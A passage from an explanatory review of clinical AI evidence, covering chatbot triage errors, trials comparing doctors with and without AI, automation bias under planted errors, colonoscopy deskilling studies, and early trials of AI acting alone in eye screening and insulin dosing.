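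Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the participants were describing somebody else's illness. That objection is partly valid, but it also applies to the actors in Google's trials, which the JAMA paper cites in AI's favour. Nor does it explain why models that had every fact still chose the wrong level of care in more than four cases out of ten.

The Oxford trial used models from 2024, and newer ones probably ask better questions. A system's design may matter as much as its underlying model. AMIE leads the conversation as a doctor would and tracks the information it still lacks, whereas a general chatbot mostly responds to whatever the user types. In Boston, AMIE got the information it needed from most patients, who were real and untrained. The Oxford result is therefore a strong reason not to assume that a model's exam score will carry over to use by the public, but it is weaker evidence against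 systems built to take a history.

A chatbot designed for health questions can still misjudge urgency. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and the next month Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai published a test of it in Nature Medicine. They gave it 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex or race, or what the family thought. They then compared its advice with the urgency that doctors had assigned.

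ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but told some patients who needed an emergency department to seek care within a day or two. These included patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and patients whose breathing was failing. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if the message mentioned that friends or family thought the symptoms were minor. Its messages about suicide helplines appeared unpredictably.

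That matters for the woman with chest discomfort, who would probably tell the chatbot she thinks it is indigestion. The test has limits. Researchers wrote the messages, many of them about borderline cases, and OpenAI may have improved the product since. But many of the errors were in emergencies, and someone using a chatbot alone has no clinician to notice them.

All the patients who chatted with Cedars-Sinai's AI then saw a doctor, which is much safer than using AI alone at home at night.

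### Better decisions and healthier patients

Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician, replied to the JAMA essay by drawing on the history of quality improvement. Researchers in that field have long judged care by its structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what clinicians do) and outcomes (what happens to patients), and they learned that better processes do not reliably lead to better outcomes. Ranji writes that some processes are closely tied to patients' health, but that hospitals have widely adopted others on weak evidence. He cites the Kenyan trial as a recent example in which the process improved but the outcome did not.

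Most of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors is about processes such as gathering facts, choosing tests and naming the disease. A supporter of autonomous AI could answer that correct diagnosis is one of the processes most closely tied to health, at least when the disease is dangerous and treatable. We don't need a trial to know that recognising a heart attack helps the patient. Diagnosing a viral rash or an ordinary sore back may change very little. AI's advantage therefore matters most in serious cases that doctors miss, and a trial in which 98% of patients recover contains few of those.

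No study has yet randomly assigned patients with a new symptom to an AI alone or to a doctor and compared their health months later. Researchers also don't know how often AI alone would send healthy people for tests they don't need, because the hard cases used to test MAI-DxO included no healthy people, and no patient in Boston followed AMIE's plan. No one has shown how many serious diseases a general chatbot catches or misses among people who already rely on one, because those who stay at home on its advice don't appear in a clinic's records.

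A trial that could answer these questions would have to be large. Suppose 2% of patients do badly under ordinary care and better diagnosis could prevent a fifth of those cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 35,000 patients, more than three times as many as in Kenya. They would need fewer if they chose a condition that doctors often miss and that does lasting damage, such as a heart attack with unusual symptoms. But an ethics committee would be most reluctant to leave patients with such conditions to an AI alone.

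## Does a doctor using AI do better than the AI alone?

Designers of medical software have long expected doctors to do better with a computer than without one. In 2009 Charles Friedman, an American specialist in health informatics, proposed a "fundamental theorem" of the field, which says that a person working with an information resource does better than the same person unaided. The theorem describes the goal of such software and has not been proved mathematically. Friedman also noted that it can hold only if the resource offers something the person does not already know.

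Friedman's theorem compares a doctor who has AI with a doctor who doesn't. Many people expect something stronger, that a doctor and AI together will beat either one alone. The difference hardly mattered when no software could diagnose as well as a doctor, because any pair that beat the doctor also beat the software. It matters a great deal once the AI is better than the doctor. If AI raises a doctor's score from 75% to 85% but scores 90% by itself, the theorem holds, but the AI alone still does better than the doctor using it.

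### When a doctor improves on the AI

The rule given earlier for when a doctor's review reduces errors also yields the accuracy of the pair. It needs three quantities:

- *a* is the share of cases the AI gets right.
- *c* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the doctor corrects.
- *o* is the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor overturns.

The pair can reach the right answer in two ways. Either the AI is right and the doctor leaves its answer alone, or the AI is wrong and the doctor replaces its answer with the right one. Adding the two gives

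accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

The pair beats the AI's own accuracy, *a*, under the same condition as before, which in these terms is

(1 − *a*)*c* > *a* × *o*.

The same doctor can raise a weaker AI's accuracy and lower a stronger one's. Suppose the doctor corrects 40% of an AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, an AI that is right 80% of the time makes 200 mistakes. The doctor corrects 80 of them and overrules 40 right answers, so accuracy rises to 84%. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes. The doctor corrects 20 of them and overrules about 48 right answers, so accuracy falls to about 92%. The review does more harm than good if the doctor overrules more than 10% of the first AI's right answers, or more than about 2% of the second's.

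A doctor who accepts everything the AI proposes is exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better, the doctor has to disagree when the AI is wrong. Even a less accurate doctor can do this. A doctor who is right in 70% of cases could still improve an AI that is right in 90% by overruling it only on the kinds of case where it tends to fail. The claim in JAMA that a doctor makes a better AI's results worse is therefore about how doctors behave, and only experiments can show whether it is true.

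The formula counts every mistake equally, but weighting mistakes by harm can change whether the doctor's review helps. Take the AI that is right 95% of the time and the doctor who overturns 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the doctor removes 20 errors and adds about 48. The pair is less accurate than the AI alone, but review still reduces total harm if the average error removed is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the average error added. A doctor could also raise the pair's accuracy by correcting dozens of trivial mistakes, but do more harm overall by cancelling a few urgent referrals.

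### Scores with and without AI

Several experiments have measured doctors without AI, doctors with it, and the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) started much of the present argument with *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 US doctors to work through vignettes with or without GPT-4. Everett and colleagues then used the same six vignettes to test a version of GPT-4 customised to work with doctors.

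Three more studies appeared in 2026. Huang, Ling and colleagues (*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, 2026) used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease and an AI called PULSE, which searches the medical literature before making a diagnosis. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google (*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, 2026) asked nine primary care doctors to write plans for 200 vignettes and then revise them after reading the AI's plan. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 2026) tested AICare, which estimates a patient's risk from a long series of records.

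| Experiment | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning score | 75% | 85% if the AI answered first, 82% if second | 87% |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 23% for residents, 35% for junior specialists | 45% to 62%, depending on the doctor | 57% |
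| Bergamaschi and colleagues | Plans that followed guidance | 50.5% | 70.0% | 81.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Correct estimate of risk | 62.5% | 72.5% | 80% |

People scored higher with AI than without it in every experiment, as Friedman would have expected, though the differences in the first and last experiments could easily be due to chance. But except for a few doctors who used PULSE, people with AI scored lower than the AI alone.

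The gap was clearest in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between the AI and either group of doctors who used it, but their trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. The accuracy figures for AICare come from only eight clinicians and ten patients.

### Access to a chatbot was not enough

Goh and colleagues ran their trial in late 2023. They gave half the doctors an ordinary ChatGPT account but no training in how to use it. Both groups could look things up as they normally would. Each doctor had an hour to finish as many of the six cases as possible.

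The score covered plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and up to three next steps. GPT-4's 92% is therefore not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly, so it cannot be used as *a* in the formula. It also came from only three runs through the six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand, whereas the doctors had to write their own.

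Perhaps the doctors asked poor questions, or stuck to their first impressions and dismissed good suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. It also notes that the true effect of giving doctors GPT-4 could plausibly lie between 4 points worse and 8 points better, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to argue for diagnosis without a doctor, partly because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts in each case.

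Everett and colleagues tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Their version of GPT-4 compared the doctor's opinion with its own, criticised both, and invited discussion. Doctors using it scored 7 to 10 points higher than doctors without AI, whereas the ordinary chatbot had added about 2 points. Most of the gain came from preventing very low scores.

GPT-4 alone scored no better in the later trial, with a median of about 90% compared with 92% in Goh's trial, so the improvement must have come from the design, the doctors, or both. Fewer of the doctors in the later trial were new to generative AI, and doctors were not randomly assigned to the ordinary or customised version. Still, doctors with AI were 16 points behind the AI alone in the first trial and only 2 to 5 points behind in the second, so part of the original gap was probably avoidable.

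### Who should answer first

In Everett's randomised trial, doctors' total scores did not differ significantly by whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after giving their own. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher. Doctors who saw it second improved on their original diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and did worse in 12.

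The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The doctors pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and GPT-4 seems to have copied from them despite an instruction to analyse the case first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second. When it answered first, its list included all three of an unaided doctor's diagnoses only 3% of the time. A doctor who reads their own opinion repeated back may become more confident without learning anything. A clinic could avoid this by having the AI record its opinion before it receives the doctor's.

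Huang and colleagues compared two similar ways of using PULSE. Five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then reviewed PULSE's answer and could change their own. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answer from the start.

The five doctors who answered before seeing PULSE's answer all improved after seeing it, but none beat PULSE. They fixed between 35% and 47% of their initial mistakes. (The *c* in the formula measures the reverse, how often the doctor corrected the AI.) The doctor's final diagnosis was right and PULSE's wrong, or the other way around, in only 6% to 15% of cases, so these doctors had little chance to outperform it.

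Doctors who had PULSE from the start varied much more. Depending on the doctor, they were right where PULSE was wrong in 3.7% to 17.1% of all cases, and wrong where PULSE was right in 7.3% to 24.4%. The formula's condition compares these two shares. Of the 35 cases PULSE got wrong, the most any doctor got right was 14, so *c* was 0.40 for that doctor. PULSE was right in the other 47 cases, and individual doctors went wrong in 6 (13%) to 20 (43%) of them.

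PULSE was right only 57% of the time, so a doctor had many errors to correct. With *c* at 0.40, a doctor could have overturned about 30% of PULSE's right answers and still matched its accuracy. The best specialist beat PULSE by only two cases out of 82, and the best resident by four. The study cannot show which order is better, because it split just 11 people into two groups and gives no sign of having assigned them at random.

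Huang and colleagues' results suggest that doctors and AI make somewhat different mistakes. PULSE tended to choose exotic or cancerous explanations, and could mistake high calcium caused by lying still for a sign of cancer. Residents missed rare conditions that PULSE recognised, such as Liddle syndrome, an inherited form of high blood pressure. One senior specialist, working without AI, diagnosed 66% of the cases correctly, somewhat more than PULSE, though the difference could be chance. Huang and colleagues did not report how that specialist would have done with PULSE. That result would be useful because an expert and an AI with similar accuracy but different mistakes seem the most likely to do better together than either does alone.

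### Deciding what to do for the patient

Goh's group ran a second trial, on management plans, and published the final version in 2025. The preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, describes 92 doctors who worked through five cases with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by about 6.5 points, but those who used it took about two minutes longer per case. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 had barely helped doctors with diagnosis, so a result for one task may not hold for another.

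In the Google study, Bergamaschi and colleagues checked plans against BMJ Best Practice, a reference work summarising medical evidence for clinicians. Each doctor wrote a plan, read one from Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, and kept or revised the original. After revision, 51 of the 200 plans got a better grade and 6 got a worse one. AI helped least with ordinary clinic cases, where the share of plans that followed guidance rose from 61% to 74%. On cases normally sent to a specialist, the share doubled from 30% to 60%. The smaller gain on clinic cases is what Friedman's condition would lead us to expect, since primary care doctors already know much of what the AI could tell them about those cases.

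The same automated grader found that 163 of the AI's 200 plans followed the guidance. The doctors had read those plans and still scored 11.5 percentage points lower, so they must have left out many suggestions that would have raised their score.

That does not necessarily make their plans worse for patients. The grading penalised a missing step more than an unnecessary one, and an AI can easily list every test in the textbook. Doctors write shorter notes, postpone some tests until a later visit and skip those unlikely to change anything. Bergamaschi and colleagues say the study was not designed to show whether AI outperforms doctors. They also describe a doctor who rightly rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid drug before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

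The AI's large lead over the doctors in following guidance almost disappears when only the most dangerous errors are counted. The grader found a major error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency, in one of the AI's plans and two of the doctors' revised plans. Before the doctors saw the AI's advice, four of their plans had one. These numbers are too small to show which was safer.

The doctors also improved partly by taking a second look at their plans, but it is unclear how much this helped because no comparison group revised its plans without AI. A better model than Gemini 3 Flash was also available. On a larger set of 3,200 cases, Gemini 3 Flash followed the guidance 79.7% of the time with the setup the doctors used, while a newer version, Gemini 3.8 Flash, followed it 84.6% of the time. Doctors would probably write better plans with the newer model, but each good suggestion they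 rejected would also leave them further behind the model.

### A lighter workload

AI may be worth having even if it does not make a doctor more accurate. Zhu and colleagues tested AICare, a tool that shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which measurements drive it, with a short summary written by an LLM. The 16 clinicians who took part, all in China, included nurses and students as well as doctors. Kidney staff predicted whether patients with kidney failure would die within a year, and obstetrics staff estimated the risk of premature birth.

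With AICare, the clinicians' average workload rating fell from 47.5 to 41.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, and their confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. They took about as long as before, and the apparent 10-point gain in accuracy could easily have been due to chance. Senior clinicians seemed to become more accurate and junior ones less accurate, but one group had five people and the other had three, which is too few to conclude much from either change.

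A tool like this might help a tired doctor make fewer mistakes late in the day, but a session of about an hour would not show that. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because clinicians who feel surer without being right more often may be slower to ask a colleague or order a test that would show they were wrong. However, several of the senior clinicians used the charts to challenge AICare's reasoning, and one chief physician stopped trusting it when it gave weight to a measurement that made no medical sense to her.

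### How well the JAMA premise holds up

The largest body of evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis of 106 experiments that the JAMA article relies on. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The shortfall was about a quarter of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. Compared with the better of the two alone, pairs tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating something, such as a piece of text.

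This supports the JAMA paper, since diagnosis is a decision. But the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, most were not about medicine, and few used anything like a current LLM. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. So they provide little evidence about dividing the work so that the person and the AI each do what they do best, as Rajpurkar and Topol propose for normal and abnormal scans.

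*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten published studies of medical work with LLMs that met its criteria by June 2025. In two of them combined, people did about 5 points better on average on diagnosis and management when they had an LLM. But the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from 32 points worse to 41 points better, which is too wide a range to guide a hospital. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, people using the AI did not always do better than the AI by itself.

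The JAMA premise is that a doctor will fail to improve on a better AI and will make its results worse. The experiments support the first part fairly well, at least for written cases, but support for the second is mixed. In Goh's first trial, doctors with GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4 alone, and doctors who reviewed AMIE's cases worsened more diagnoses than they improved. In Goh's second trial and in Everett's, doctors with AI scored close enough to the AI alone that they may not have made its results worse. The doctors who beat PULSE are a reason to doubt that the premise always holds, though their margins were slim.

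All of these experiments used cases on paper or on a screen, and none changed a patient's treatment. They probably understate how useful doctors are in person, because the doctor and the AI worked from the same facts. But the doctors also knew that someone would grade their answers, and doctors with a full waiting room may give the AI's advice much less thought.

The age of the models also matters. Goh's two trials and Everett's trial all used GPT-4. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but doctors could be more or less likely to catch each one. The remaining mistakes may be obvious, or they may occur only in cases that doctors also find hard.

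The results are therefore most relevant to a doctor who reviews an AI's work without examining the patient. If that doctor reads only the AI's notes on the woman with chest discomfort, the doctor and the AI have the same facts, much as they did in these experiments. A doctor who examines her and records an ECG has information the AI lacked, and a better chance of improving on its answer.

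## Can a supervising doctor catch the AI's mistakes?

The copilot model and supervised AI both rely on a doctor to notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments where researchers put errors into the AI's advice, doctors missed many of them. But errors were far more common in those experiments than they would be with a good AI, and nobody knows how often doctors catch rare errors in ordinary work.

### Why the check is weak

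Suppose a doctor supervises an AI that makes 200 decisions a day and spends two minutes reviewing each. The review takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. Two minutes is long enough to read a short note, but usually not the conversation behind it. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, it makes two errors a day, and a doctor who catches half of them corrects one error in nearly seven hours of review.

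Editing an AI draft can also take longer than writing a reply from scratch, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*. Researchers at Dartmouth studied 146,000 messages between patients and their primary care doctors and tested AI drafts against real replies. The drafts could take longer to edit because they often contained errors and needless detail or failed to ask a relevant question.

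A supervising doctor's attention may fade during the day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* analysed 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, about half of them with AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. With AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of the day's first three patients but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The researchers suspect that doctors tired of the alerts. Doctors supervising a very accurate AI have a different problem, because they almost never have a mistake to catch.

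An LLM's answer is also harder to check than a mark on a screen, where a doctor can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a polyp. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, although nobody has tested whether this explains why doctors gain so little from LLMs. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI's answer the harder it is to check. An LLM's fluent explanation gives little warning of a mistake, since it can sound just as confident when it is wrong.

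Omissions may be the hardest errors for a supervising doctor to see. If the AI never asked a woman with chest discomfort about sweating, its note will read like a straightforward case of indigestion.

### Planted errors in an LLM's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's ordinary advice. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

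NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI. Those with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Every doctor in the trial had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that 20 hours were not enough to protect them. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing a correct hint rather than following a wrong one. But in a simulation with 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level that people reached without AI.

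Doctors who sign an AI's drafts can miss errors too. In another simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. All but one doctor sent at least one message containing an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

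Doctors who reviewed AMIE's notes, however, consistently corrected details the AI had invented, perhaps because they had the transcript beside the note.

### When radiologists trust the wrong advice

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

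An AI can also mislead by failing to mark anything. In a British study published in July 2026, ten readers of screening mammograms examined 60 cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39% for cancers the AI had missed. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these scans slightly less closely than before.

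The same readers handled false alarms better with the AI than without it. When it flagged something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they worked alone. A supervising doctor might therefore reject a needless scan but overlook a referral that the AI never suggested, which is the more dangerous mistake for the woman with chest discomfort.

It is unclear whether explanations solve the problem. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12 percentage points higher than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help doctors find and correct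 the AI's errors.

Their data only weakly support that conclusion. Radiologists who saw the reasoning still followed wrong advice 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it wrote out its reasoning. When the researchers compared only cases in which every kind of advice was right or every kind was wrong, the benefit of the reasoning was no longer significant. A ranked list of five diagnoses, which should encourage doctors to consider alternatives, had the worst results. Radiologists who saw such a list adopted the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

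The AI was wrong in at least a fifth of cases in all these experiments, and in half of cases in the Pakistani trial's flawed group. Doctors who see errors that often may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in a clinic. But no real patient was at risk, so the doctors may also have taken less care. The experiments show that doctors can be misled, but can't be used to reliably estimate how often this happens in practice.

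### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at recognising its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI about three months afterwards. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

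This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but could not correct for unrecorded differences. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

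Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients in the later period, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, so a change in patients or workload may have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials exaggerate AI's benefit because doctors in the comparison group already depend on it.

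Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so the levels in the table are not directly comparable between countries.

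| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started, though the result for the experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall of about five percentage points. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one centre for three years and also found no decline in performance in procedures done without AI. Together, these studies make a large and general loss of skill at colonoscopy look unlikely.

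These studies don't establish whether relying on AI weakens a doctor's diagnostic reasoning, because spotting a polyp is a visual task. A doctor who lets an AI write every differential diagnosis might lose the ability to write one, but none of the studies tested that.

### Trainees who never learn it

Trainees may never acquire the skill. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* calls this "never-skilling", and calls it "mis-skilling" when trainees learn to do something wrong from an AI's errors.

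The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Once it was off, almost none of that gain remained after adjusting for which doctor performed each procedure, so they had learned little from using it. They had all performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so the study provides little evidence about doctors who learn with AI from the first day.

Beginners also have trouble judging AI advice. In one study, more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's wrong answers, according to *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the gain. Less experienced doctors may therefore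 benefit most from AI while being the least able to supervise it.

Today's supervisors learned by taking histories and making diagnoses themselves. If AI takes over that work, hospitals will have to give trainees other ways to practise, or in 20 years they will have fewer doctors able to check the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* proposes an experiment that would randomly assign residency programmes to different levels of early access to AI and then test the trainees without it.

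### What might make the check stronger

Showing doctors cues about how reliable an AI's advice is has worked fairly well against planted errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. The score was the average of ratings from three other LLMs. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, though the true benefit could be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points.

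The trial does not show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference, because the same doctors saw both. The traffic light helps only if the other LLMs detect the error, and they may detect a planted mistake more easily than one that LLMs in general tend to make.

A clinic could go further and show the doctor only risky or doubtful cases, as Zabolotnii and colleagues propose. If 20 of the day's 200 decisions reached the doctor, he or she could spend 20 minutes on each instead of two. Nobody has tested their scheme, but there is related evidence from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, an AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the reading workload fell by 44% and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double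 reading. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common, so radiologists do not seem to have missed more of them under the lighter review. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that a clinic can safely leave cases unread.

Asking doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should make them less likely to adopt its mistakes. The trials that compared the two orders did not clearly favour this one, and they did not deliberately include errors in the AI's answers, so its protection against bad advice is unproven. It would also take up much of the time AI saves, because the doctor would have to work out every case. A clinic might reserve it for dangerous complaints such as chest pain.

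Adding a second doctor would still let many errors through. In the study of patient messages, about 65% to 75% of doctors let a faulty draft through. If two doctors reviewed each draft and missed errors independently, both would miss the error 42% to 56% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, since both are likely to miss a subtle error. The second doctor also should not see the first one's verdict. In another experiment cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. If the two reviewers disagree, as reviewers have in Utah, someone has to decide between them. Double reading is routine in breast screening, but its value for checking an LLM's advice is unproven.

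Clinics could also plant known errors among the AI's real decisions and record how many the doctor catches. Researchers do this in experiments, but using it as a routine safeguard is only an idea so far. It would measure doctors' attention directly, unlike a count of how often they overrule the AI. Two planted errors a day would give about 40 in a working month. If the doctor caught 28 of them, the true catch rate would probably lie between 55% and 82%, which is precise enough to identify a doctor who has stopped reading. The software would have to stop any planted error the doctor approved from reaching a patient. The planted errors would also need to be as subtle as real ones, or the results would falsely reassure the clinic.

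A doctor who reviews one case at a time cannot detect some of an AI's failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospitals can find such failures only by comparing an AI's decisions with what later happened to large numbers of patients.

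To prevent deskilling, experts cited by The Decoder want doctors to practise regularly without AI. Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now", and his own study gives reason to doubt that regular practice is enough. In the Polish centres, the date determined whether AI was used, so doctors still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without it. If they lost skill, that much practice did not prevent it. But the fall in detection may instead have come from the clinics being busier, in which case experienced doctors may not need set periods of practice without AI. The case for such practice is stronger for trainees, because they are still building the skill.

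## What the first trials of AI acting alone have shown

Few AI systems have made clinical decisions that took effect before a doctor reviewed them. One of the best-known looks for a single eye disease, and another adjusted the dose of a single drug. Utah now lets companies test AI that renews prescriptions and, since autumn 2026, AI that starts them. But a doctor approved every renewal in Utah's first published results, so those results are for AI under close supervision.

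### Screening for one eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can often save sight, but many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

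Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, and his colleagues published its main trial in npj Digital Medicine in 2018. They recruited 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites. Clinic staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a few hours' training. Specialist photographers then took a fuller set of images, which experts at a separate reading centre graded to establish who had retinopathy.

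Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. IDx-DR detected 87.2% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity). Both figures were above the targets set in advance, 85% and 82.5%. The system missed about 25 people who needed a specialist and referred nearly one in ten of those who didn't need one.

The AI missed one case of retinopathy in eight, a rate that would be unacceptable in an emergency department. But retinopathy usually worsens slowly, so next year's test can still find most of the missed cases if the patient comes back. A specialist also examines everyone the AI refers before treating them. The AI therefore acts alone at only one step, where most mistakes can be corrected. The trial measured accuracy but did not follow patients to see whether fewer of them lost their sight.

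### Adjusting one drug

The insulin trial cited in the JAMA essay came closer to treatment. In 2023 Ashwin Nayak and colleagues at Stanford described a trial of 32 adults in JAMA Network Open, all with type 2 diabetes and needing to start or adjust a daily insulin injection. Finding the right dose takes repeated small changes, because too little insulin leaves blood sugar high and too much can make it dangerously low.

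Half of the patients got a smart speaker with a voice AI. The AI asked about their blood sugar, their insulin use and any symptoms of low blood sugar, then told them how much insulin to inject, following dosing rules a clinician had chosen. The other half adjusted their insulin through their clinic in the usual way.

Patients with the speaker reached the best dose in a median of 15 days. At least half of the patients without it had not reached the best dose when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had their blood sugar under control, compared with 4 of the 16 without it.

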